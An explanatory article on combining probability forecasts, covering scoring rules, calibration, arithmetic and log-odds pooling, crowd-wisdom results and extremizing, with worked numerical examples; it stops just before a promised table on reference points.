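# How to Combine Many Probability Forecasts into One

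## How probability forecasts are scored and pooled

Forecast aggregation, or pooling, uses a stated rule to combine several probability forecasts of the same event into one that a decision-maker can use. Weather services pool the output of different models, intelligence agencies the judgments of analysts, and public forecasting websites the entries of volunteers. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have proposed many rules, from the plain average to formulas with weights fitted on past results. The choice of rule often barely changes the answer, but it matters a great deal when some of the probabilities are very small and the forecasters disagree widely, as happens with estimates of the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

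### Questions, probabilities and odds

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. A typical example, from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), is whether the U.S. Consumer Price Index will show a rise of at least 4.0% over the year in the official report for March 2026. The forecaster answers with a probability p between 0 and 1, using only information available at the time. Once the report comes out, the question "resolves" to Yes, recorded as 1, or No, recorded as 0.

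The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 0.25 become 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit.

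| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 (0.020) | −3.89 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 (0.053) | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 (0.111) | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 (0.25) | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 (1) | 0 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 (1.5) | +0.41 |

Log odds are useful because evidence adds up on that scale. Suppose a news report is three times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the report triples the odds, whatever they were before. Someone at 10% moves to 25%, and someone at 60% moves to about 82%. Both moves add 1.10 to the log odds, though they differ in percentage points. A move from 0.1% to 0.01% is too small to see on a chart of probabilities, but it takes far more evidence to justify than a move from 60% to 50%.

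### Two scores, and calibration

The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he complained that existing systems tempted weather forecasters to hedge, that is, to forecast something other than what they expected. He added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice what the modern formula gives. In his example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored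 0.42.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 20% scores 1.61 if the event happens and 0.22 if it does not. Some authors flip the sign so that higher scores are better, which makes published figures easy to misread.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what he believes (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). If he believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20%, his expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. It worsens to 0.17 if he reports 10% or 30%, and to 0.20 if he reports zero. Under the log score, reporting zero gives an infinite expected penalty, because he thinks the event might happen.

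That last difference matters for rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The two scores can therefore rank forecasters in opposite orders. If 2 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time has an average Brier score of 0.0200 and beats one who said 6% every time, at 0.0212. On the log score, the second forecaster wins, 0.117 to 0.139. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of questions. They also note that, among public platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. A claim that one pooling rule beats another therefore needs to include which score was used.

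Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to twenty events, of which three happened (15%), and 70% to ten events, of which six happened (60%). The gaps are 5 and 10 points, and the weighted average is 6.7 points.

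A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% of 965 questions resolved to Yes. Someone who answered 28.5% to every question would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.204. The language model GPT-OSS-120B, before any training in forecasting, had a calibration error of 11 points but a better Brier score, 0.186, because it could partly tell likely events from unlikely ones. Brier noted in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 1, provided they are justified.

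### The basic rules, on one panel

Suppose five forecasters give the same event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The table below shows four rules that need no record of past performance. The first column of results is for this panel, the second is for a panel in the middle of the scale (20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%), and the third is for the original panel with the 2% replaced by 0.01%.

| Rule | Formula | 2, 5, 10, 20, 60% | 20, 30, 40, 50, 70% | 0.01, 5, 10, 20, 60% |
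|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 19.4% | 42.0% | 19.0% |
| Trimmed mean | drop the k lowest and k highest, average the rest (here k = 1) | 11.7% | 40.0% | 11.7% |
| Median | the middle value, or the average of the two middle values | 10.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o / (1 + o) | 11.9% | 41.1% | 4.5% |

The geometric mean of odds is the least familiar of these, and the easiest way to compute it is to average the log odds. For the first panel, the log odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and +0.41. Their average is −2.00, which corresponds to odds of 0.135 and a probability of 11.9%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities directly gives 10.4% for Yes and 76.9% for No, which together fall 13 points short of 100%. Rescaling the two so that they add to 100% also gives 11.9% for Yes.

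Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, present the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds as one recipe: transform each forecast, average the results, and undo the transformation. The arithmetic mean uses no transformation, and the geometric mean of odds uses log odds. Statisticians call these the linear pool and the logarithmic pool, especially when forecasters have unequal weights, in which case a weighted average replaces the plain one. The median is instead the most extreme form of trimming, since it discards everything except the middle.

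In the second column, all four answers lie within two points of one another. Between 10% and 90%, log-odds are close to a linear function of probability, so averaging log-odds gives nearly the same result as averaging probabilities. For forecasts in that range, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ by at most about 7 points, and reaching that takes a lopsided panel, such as three forecasters at 10% and two at 73%. The median can be much further from both. If three people say 10% and two say 90%, the mean is 42% and the geometric mean of odds is 39%, but the median is 10%.

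Outside that range the rules give different results. In the original panel, one of the five forecasters, at 60%, supplies 12 of the arithmetic mean's 19.4 percentage points. In the third column, one forecaster has moved from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean falls by less than half a point and the median and trimmed mean do not change, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 11.9% to 4.5%. The larger drop is an advantage if that forecaster has good evidence, since the arithmetic mean then almost ignores the most informative forecast on the panel. But if he typed the number carelessly, the geometric mean of odds has let one mistake cut the group's estimate by more than half.

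A forecast of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, so a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Researchers handle this by convention. Peng and colleagues return zero if someone says 0 and nobody says 1, and return 50% if the panel contains both. Others replace zeros with a small positive probability, or floor, before pooling, and the choice of floor can change the pooled forecast substantially. Two papers by the statistician Ville Satopää and the same co-authors used different floors on data from the same tournaments. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) replaced zeros with 0.01%, and *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with 1%. If the 2% forecast in the panel above were a zero, the geometric mean of odds would be 4.5% with the first floor and 10.5% with the second.

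One outcome cannot show whether 10%, 12% or 19% is the right pooled forecast for the original panel. The highest forecast scores best if the event happens, and the lowest scores best if it does not. The arithmetic mean gets a better average Brier score than the geometric mean of odds only if events with panels like this one happen more than about 15.6% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. It takes several hundred independent questions to tell a frequency of 12% from one of 19% by counting outcomes.

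### Why honest forecasters disagree

The other way to choose is to ask why the five forecasts differ. Satopää and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, separate three reasons. Noise is random variation in a forecaster's judgment that is unrelated to the outcome. Bias is consistent error in one direction. Information is what the forecaster knows that is relevant to the event, and two people with no noise or bias will still disagree if they know different things.

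Their example is a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows only the rules should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise. The expected Brier scores are 0.125 for the informed forecaster, 0.1875 for the one who knows only the rules, 0.200 for the biased one and 0.25 for the noisy one. The informed and noisy forecasters give the same spread of answers, but the noisy one's expected score is twice as bad.

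If every forecaster in a group has been misled by a different unrelated coin, about half say 50% and half say 0%. The arithmetic mean is then close to 25%, the best answer anyone could give without seeing a toss, while the geometric mean of odds is 0%, which is badly wrong. Now suppose there are only two forecasters, one of whom saw the first toss land heads while the other saw the second land tails. They also say 50% and 0%, but the right answer is now 0%, which the geometric mean of odds gives and the arithmetic mean, at 25%, does not. If both tosses land heads, each of the two says 50%, and the right answer is 100%. No average can reach it, because an average stays within the range of its inputs. Going beyond that range takes a further step such as extremizing, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50% or from a base rate. If the whole group shares the belief in the 60% coin, everyone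 says 36%, and every rule in the table gives 36% too.

Evidence from real forecasts suggests that averaging helps mostly by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues (2022) studied forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by U.S. intelligence from 2011 to 2015. For untrained people forecasting 30 days before the answer was known, taking the arithmetic mean improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved it by about 0.07, while added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. These contributions can't be observed directly, so Satopää and colleagues estimated them by fitting a statistical model.

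The added bias arises because random errors near the ends of the scale pull an average of probabilities toward 50%. Someone whose actual view is 3% can err upward by a lot but downward by at most 3 points. Averaging on a scale without end points removes most of this bias. The 2022 paper used probits, which are similar to log odds but based on the normal distribution. The probit average of the 2-to-60% panel is 13.3%.

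It is rarely possible to tell from a single panel's forecasts why its members disagree. Separating noise from bias takes forecasts on many events, and Satopää and colleagues call it "arguably impossible" for one event. But the person pooling the forecasts may know how the forecasters worked. Members of one team who have argued over the same evidence probably disagree because of noise, so an average suits them. People who worked alone from different sources are more likely to have information the others lack, and an average will lose some of it.

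## What the mathematics says about averaging

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth competed to guess how much meat an ox would yield after slaughter. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the actual weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's working papers to correct both figures. The median was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197 pounds, which was also the mean guess.

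The individual guesses were much worse, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. A quarter of the competitors guessed 1,162 or less and a quarter guessed 1,236 or more. Only one guessed the correct weight.

Galton thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge a political issue. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most of the entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who estimated the weight of cattle for a living. Another correspondent, Hooker, preferred the mean to the median. Galton defended the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. One contest can't settle the choice between mean and median, but it raises the question of why the errors of 787 people should cancel.

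### The crowd against its average member

Part of the answer is algebra, and holds for any set of forecasts. Let the forecasts be p₁ to pₙ, their mean m and the outcome y. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term is zero, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

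(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. For the panel of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 19.4% and the variance is 0.04494. If the event does not happen, the forecasters' average Brier score is 0.08258. Subtracting the variance gives 0.03764, which is 0.194 squared, the Brier score of the mean. If the event happens, the forecasters' average score is 0.69458 and the mean scores 0.64964.

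The mean therefore beats the average individual score whenever forecasters disagree, whatever the outcome, but it may not beat most of the individuals. If the event doesn't happen, the forecasters at 2%, 5% and 10% all score better than the mean. The average individual score is still worse than the mean's, because the forecaster at 60% scores 0.36.

More disagreement makes a crowd more accurate only if the variance of its forecasts rises by more than the average individual error, and the two usually rise together. Suppose the forecaster at 60% moves to 90% and the event does not happen. The variance more than doubles, from 0.045 to 0.108, but the mean's Brier score worsens from 0.038 to 0.065.

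### Correlated errors

How much a crowd gains from more members depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all n² variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is

s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

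As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the crowd's error when each individual's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

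If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, the average of an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as the average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent forecasters. Going from 20 members to 100 barely improves accuracy. Errors are correlated when forecasters read the same newspapers, use the same model or copy one another. Any bias common to the whole group adds further error, which averaging does not reduce.

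The same arithmetic shows when a weaker forecaster is worth adding. Suppose someone averages an unbiased forecaster with a second whose errors are larger. If the errors are independent, the average is more accurate than the first forecaster alone as long as the standard deviation of the second's errors is less than 1.73 times that of the first's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30 times.

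Clintin Davis-Stober and three colleagues worked out more general conditions in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014). They called a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a lower expected squared error than one member drawn at random, and they let the draw favour better members. They found that even with biased and correlated judgments, the crowd loses only if the draw picks a highly skilled member almost every time. They also found that crowds do better when members' judgments differ systematically than when they are independent. One person then tends to be too high when another is too low, which is a negative r in the formula above. Averaging two forecasters with a correlation of −0.5 halves the average error of a single forecaster, while averaging two independent ones reduces it by 29%.

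### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result for votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote independently on a yes/no question, the majority decides, and each juror has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If p is 60%, a jury of three is right 64.8% of the time, a jury of 11 about 75%, and a jury of 101 about 98%.

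If p is below one half, larger juries are more likely to reach the wrong verdict. When each juror is right 40% of the time, a jury of three is right 35.2% of the time, a jury of eleven 25%, and a jury of 101 about 2%.

The result applies to the median forecast, because the median of an odd panel is above 50% exactly when a majority of its members' forecasts are. Shared error is a problem here too. Suppose the evidence misleads every juror in one case out of ten, and in the other nine each juror is independently right two times out of three. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall, but no jury, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time.

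A majority can be less accurate than its best member. If three independent jurors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so following the first juror alone would be better. When jurors are independent and their abilities are known, the best rule weights each vote by the log odds that the juror is right. Here the weights are 2.20 for the first juror and 0.41 for each of the others, so the first juror's vote outweighs the other two combined. In practice, the jurors' abilities are hard to know.

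### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim for diversity, that it "trumps ability", in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They modelled search rather than forecasting. A group looks for the best solution to a problem. Each member has their own way of finding improvements, and when one gets stuck, the others try to improve on the solution that member reached. The group stops when nobody can find anything better. Hong and Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently large group drawn at random does better than an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

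The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She objects that their assumptions build in the conclusion. Hong and Page assume that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other type of solver can improve on it. A large enough random group includes every type, so it always finds the best solution. They also assume that a single type is best on average and that they can draw any number of copies of each type. If the pool is large enough, the group of "best" solvers is therefore made up of copies of one solver, which all get stuck in the same places.

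Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), defended the theorem and described Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though he thought she was right to stress how much the result depends on picking the group at random. Romaniega (2023) sided with the critics and argued that Page and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem in her case for democracy, had misstated its hypotheses.

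Hong and Page's theorem, even if sound, offers little guidance on pooling forecasts. Their solvers can see at once whether a proposed step is an improvement, so a group never has to accept a bad suggestion. Forecasters can't tell whether 10% or 30% is the better forecast until the question resolves, and an average includes the bad forecasts along with the good ones. Choosing between a varied crowd and a few accurate forecasters requires data, such as the results of the geopolitical tournaments.

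### Merging outcomes and adding news

The argument so far supports averaging but does not settle which average to use. Statisticians have tried to narrow the choice by listing properties that a sensible rule should have. One is marginalization, which means that merging several outcomes into one before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.

Suppose two forecasters agree that an incumbent has a 49% chance of winning an election but disagree about her challengers. One gives challenger A 50% and challenger B 1%, and the other gives A 1% and B 50%. The linear pool (the arithmetic mean) gives A and B 25.5% each and the incumbent 49%, and she still gets 49% if the challengers are merged into one outcome before pooling. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each candidate and rescales the results to add up to 100%. It gives the incumbent 77.6%,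 although both forecasters said 49%, because each challenger has one forecast of 1%, which greatly lowers his geometric mean. If the challengers are merged first, so that the only question is whether the incumbent wins, the logarithmic pool also gives her 49%.

The linear pool avoids this because its probability for an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that event. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that, with more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also returns the experts' shared forecast when they all agree.

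The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If forecasters agree on how strongly a piece of news bears on an event, updating their forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling them and then updating. For example, if two equally weighted forecasters give 10% and 50%, and the news triples the odds, the logarithmic pool gives 50% in either order. A simple average gives 50% if the forecasters update first, but about 56% if their forecasts are averaged first.

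| Order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 30%, then 56.3% | 25%, then 50% |
| Update (to 25% and 75%), then pool | 50% | 50% |

Tripling everyone's odds adds 1.10 to each log odds and therefore to their average, so it makes no difference whether we average before or after tripling. With the arithmetic mean, the order changes the answer by six points. This matters if someone surveys experts in January and then adjusts the pooled figure for what happened in March. With an arithmetic mean, the adjusted figure would differ from the result of a second survey, even if every expert reacted to the news exactly as he did.

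The logarithmic pool also keeps two events independent when every forecaster considers them independent. The arithmetic mean can make them dependent. If one forecaster gives each event a 10% chance and another gives each 50%, their probabilities that both happen are 1% and 25%. The arithmetic mean is 30% for each event and 13% for both, but independence would require 9% for both.

No rule has all of these properties. The linear pool is the only unanimity-respecting rule that marginalizes properly, but the news example shows that it isn't externally Bayesian. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that the only rules that both marginalize properly and are externally Bayesian are those that copy a single expert. Kevin McConway had earlier shown that marginalization closely ties the pooler to linear rules.

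Some statisticians give up one of the requirements. Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that requiring marginalization was a mistake, because a Bayesian treats the experts' probabilities as data, and more detailed data can justify a different conclusion. If two forecasters each consider the other's favourite challenger almost hopeless, that is evidence about how reliable they are, and someone who learns it may reasonably change his view of the incumbent. This is a good argument against requiring marginalization, but it doesn't show that 77.6% is the right answer. The conflict does not arise for a single yes/no question, which has no outcomes to merge, but it returns when "yes" covers several different ways for the event to happen.

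### Averaging calibrated forecasts

The linear pool has another weakness, even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are not close enough to 0 and 1. The average is therefore underconfident.

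Suppose two forecasters predict events that happen half the time, and each always says either 70% or 30%. Each is right 70% of the time and is therefore calibrated, and their mistakes are independent. When both say 70%, the event happens in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of cases, because two independent signals are stronger than one. The average is still 70%, which is 20 points from the base rate when it should be 34.5, so it needs to be 1.72 times as far from 50%. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct.

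A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The covariance between an average of calibrated forecasts and the outcome is therefore the average of their variances. If the forecasts differ, the variance of the averaged forecast is smaller than this, because their differences partly cancel. Outcomes therefore move more than one point, on average, for each point the averaged forecast moves.

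Ranjan and Gneiting proposed correcting the average with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The logarithmic pool needs a correction too, because in the example it also gives 70% when both forecasters say 70%.

Real forecasters are often overconfident, and averaging's tendency toward underconfidence then helps. Suppose the same two forecasters say either 90% or 10% but are still right only 70% of the time. Each is off by 20 points on every question. When they agree on 90%, the event happens 84.5% of the time, so the average is off by 5.5 points. When they disagree, the average is exactly right. Averaging reduces the typical gap from 20 points to about 3. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the theorem from yes/no events to forecasts of quantities, where linear pooling widens the range of the forecast. The paper gives this as a reason for linear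 pooling's success in applications, because individual forecasters' ranges are often too narrow. Whether to correct a pooled forecast for underconfidence therefore depends on how confident the individual forecasters were.

### Each score has a matching pool

Another way to choose a pooling rule is by how the pooled forecast will be scored. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that every proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. The arithmetic mean matches the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds matches the log score.

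A forecaster's stake is his penalty if the event doesn't happen minus his penalty if it does. For a forecast of p, the stake is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 under the Brier score and ln p − ln(1 − p), the log odds, under the log score. The matching pool for each scoring rule is the forecast whose stake equals the average of the individual stakes. This is the average of the probabilities for the Brier score, and the forecast whose odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds for the log score.

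Neyman and Roughgarden use a subcontracting example to explain why this is a good way to pool. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has to submit a forecast and will be paid according to its score. He hires experts and pays each a share of what their own forecasts would have earned. If he submits the matching pool, he makes the same profit whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees him as much. This profit is also the margin by which he beats a randomly chosen expert on average, and the table shows it for the 2-to-60% panel.

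| Score | Pool | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Arithmetic mean | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Brier | Geometric mean of odds | −0.082 | 0.068 |
| Log | Arithmetic mean | 0.626 | 0.048 |
| Log | Geometric mean of odds | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The 0.045 in the first row is the variance of the forecasts, so the decomposition of the crowd's error is a special case of the theorem. The 0.137 in the last row is minus the logarithm of 0.872, which is the sum of the geometric means of the probabilities for Yes and No.

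The guarantee covers the worst case, but someone combining forecasts usually cares about average performance. In the earlier coin game, two forecasters each see a different toss and give the probability of two heads. The geometric mean of odds has an expected Brier score of 0.063, against 0.094 for the arithmetic mean, even though the arithmetic mean is the pooling method matched to the Brier score. The geometric mean does better because the forecasters have different information, while the theorem makes no assumption about where their forecasts come from.

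Neyman and Roughgarden also showed that the matching pool makes it easier to learn weights from experience. With any bounded score, such as the Brier score, a simple procedure that adjusts the experts' weights after each question eventually becomes nearly as accurate, on average per question, as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. This result does not cover the log score, which is unbounded.

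### The outsider and the insider

The two scores treat small probabilities very differently, and so do their pools. For example, an outsider might give an event a 10% chance, while an insider who has seen confidential documents gives it 1 in 1,000.

| Insider's forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |

The arithmetic mean again barely responds to the lower forecast. With two equally weighted forecasters, it can't fall below half of the higher forecast, however sure the other forecaster becomes. Giving the insider more weight only partly fixes this. If the insider has 90% of the weight and forecasts 1 in 1,000 while the other forecaster says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 1.09%, about ten times the insider's forecast. The geometric mean of odds with the same weights is 0.16%.

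The arithmetic mean, however, is correct under the natural assumption that exactly one of the two forecasters has the right probability and each is equally likely to be the one. The chance of the event is then half of 10% plus half of 0.1%, or 5.05%. A pooler who suspects that the insider may be badly wrong, perhaps because he is repeating his employer's official line, should reason this way. If the insider had instead said 1 in 10,000 and the event happened, the log score would be 3.0 for the arithmetic mean and 5.7 for the geometric mean of odds.

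The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks both people are reporting evidence of comparable quality and wants to average that evidence. But averaging may be wrong even then. If the outsider's 10% is only the base rate for events of this kind, and the insider started from the same base rate before reading the documents, then the outsider knows nothing that the insider doesn't, and the best forecast is the insider's.

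## Models of shared and private information, and the case for extremizing

Most forecasters, unlike the outsider in the last example, know something the others don't, so the best forecast can lie outside the range of their forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert*, illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each watch a different toss. Both tosses land heads, so each expert gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Together they have seen two heads, so the right forecast is 3/4.

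Any average of the two forecasts is 2/3, and adding experts makes the problem worse. If k experts watch one toss each, the right forecast is 3k/(k + 2) times as far from 50% as their average is. That is 1.5 times for two experts, 2.5 times for ten and nearly 3 times for a large crowd.

Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from a reference probability, usually on the log-odds scale. If L is the average of the forecasters' log odds, L₀ the log odds of the reference probability and d the extremizing factor, the new log odds are

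L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a factor below 1 moves it toward the reference. If the reference is 50%, L₀ is zero and a pooled probability p becomes p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d). In the coin example, a factor of about 1.58 turns 2/3 into 3/4.

### Why averages come out too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, set out to explain why, to their surprise, extremizing had improved the Brier scores of averaged forecasts in their work on the Good Judgment Project. They first attributed this to the compression of the probability scale at its ends, which pulls an average toward 50%. But this can't explain why extremizing also improved the median, because errors that go up as often as down don't shift the median.

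Their other explanation is that forecasters know they are missing information. Someone with one or two strong pieces of evidence for an event will suspect that the rest of the evidence might point the other way, and will move her forecast toward 50%. This can improve her score. But different people lack different evidence, so the group as a whole is missing less than each member is, and the average of their forecasts is too close to 50%.

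Baron and colleagues model this caution by assuming that each forecaster multiplies the log odds by a number c below 1. If the group's combined evidence supports 80% and c is 0.6, each forecaster says about 70%, and extremizing by 1/c, or 1.67, restores the 80%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all need this correction, while compression mainly affects the mean. In a simulation that included both effects, a single factor applied to the mean recovered the best forecasts to within half a point. The model also implies that people who think they know more need less extremizing. On the project's first-year questions, the best factor for the median was lower for self-rated experts (1.78) than for the rest (2.34).

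The argument assumes that forecasters' errors are evenly balanced around the best forecast. If most of them have read the same misleading reports, their median may be on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing moves it further in the wrong direction. Baron and colleagues also assume that a forecaster with little information moves toward 50%. That makes sense for an election between two evenly matched parties, but not for a rare event.

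### From averaging to voting

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use another coin example to show that the right pooled forecast depends on what information the forecasters share. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that the drawn coin is the two-headed one rise from 1 to 2, a probability of 2/3. If two forecasters saw this same toss, both say 2/3, and the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the coin and both landed heads, each still says 2/3, but the odds should double twice, to 4, a probability of 4/5. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

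Their general model treats the evidence as a large pool of small items for and against an event, which happens if the items in favour outweigh those against. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, and the items he sees sum to X. The sum of the unseen items is equally likely to be positive or negative and has variance 1 − δ, so his probability for the event is Φ(X / √(1 − δ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model also includes the information overlap λ, the share of one forecaster's evidence that another forecaster also has.

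Someone who knows δ and λ can work backward from each forecast to X and add up the evidence without counting the shared part twice. For n forecasters with equal shares, the pooled forecast is

Φ( (S / m) / √(1 − nδ / m) ), with m = 1 + (n − 1)λ

where S is the sum of the X values. Suppose two forecasters each say 70% and each has seen 30% of the pool. Then X is 0.44 for each of them. If they share nothing, S is 0.88 and the unseen variance is 0.4, so the pooled forecast is Φ(0.88 / 0.63), or about 92%. The table shows how the answer changes with the overlap and with how much each forecaster knows.

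| Overlap | Each has seen 10% of the evidence | Each has seen 30% of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| 0% | 86.7% | 91.7% |

Averaging is right when forecasters' information overlaps completely. When there is no overlap, the best rule resembles a vote that gives more weight to people with stronger evidence, and the forecast becomes more extreme as the group's total information grows. Satopää and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and using more extreme methods for people who study separate sources. They also use the model to explain why teams of superforecasters, the most accurate participants in the Good Judgment Project, need little extremizing. Their explanation is that each member already knows most of what the team knows.

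They prove that, when forecasters have seen different amounts of evidence, moving the probit average slightly outward is more likely to help than to hurt. But the right adjustment varies enormously between questions, and on some it is inward. The result therefore supports extremizing as a policy over many questions, but doesn't guarantee that it will help on any particular one.

Forecasts on a single question are enough to estimate the overlap. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that the forecasters know a lot, and forecasts close to one another suggest that they know the same things. Satopää and colleagues fitted δ and λ this way to the forecasts of 44 superforecasters on 123 events, one event at a time. The resulting forecasts had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the arithmetic mean. These are modest gains on a small set of questions,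 and Satopää and colleagues presented them as an illustration rather than a thorough test.

Each estimate rested on about 24 forecasts, so a few odd answers could distort it. A regularized Bayesian aggregator would reduce this problem by using a prior distribution for how much forecasters know and share, which steers estimates away from implausible values. Satopää and colleagues expected a Bayesian version to do better on one-off events, but their score of 0.123 comes from the simpler method.

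### The reference point

In both models the forecasters start from 50%. Real questions often have much lower base rates, and the choice of reference probability can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast. The geometric mean of odds for the panel of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% is 11.9%. The table shows the results of extremizing it with two different factors.

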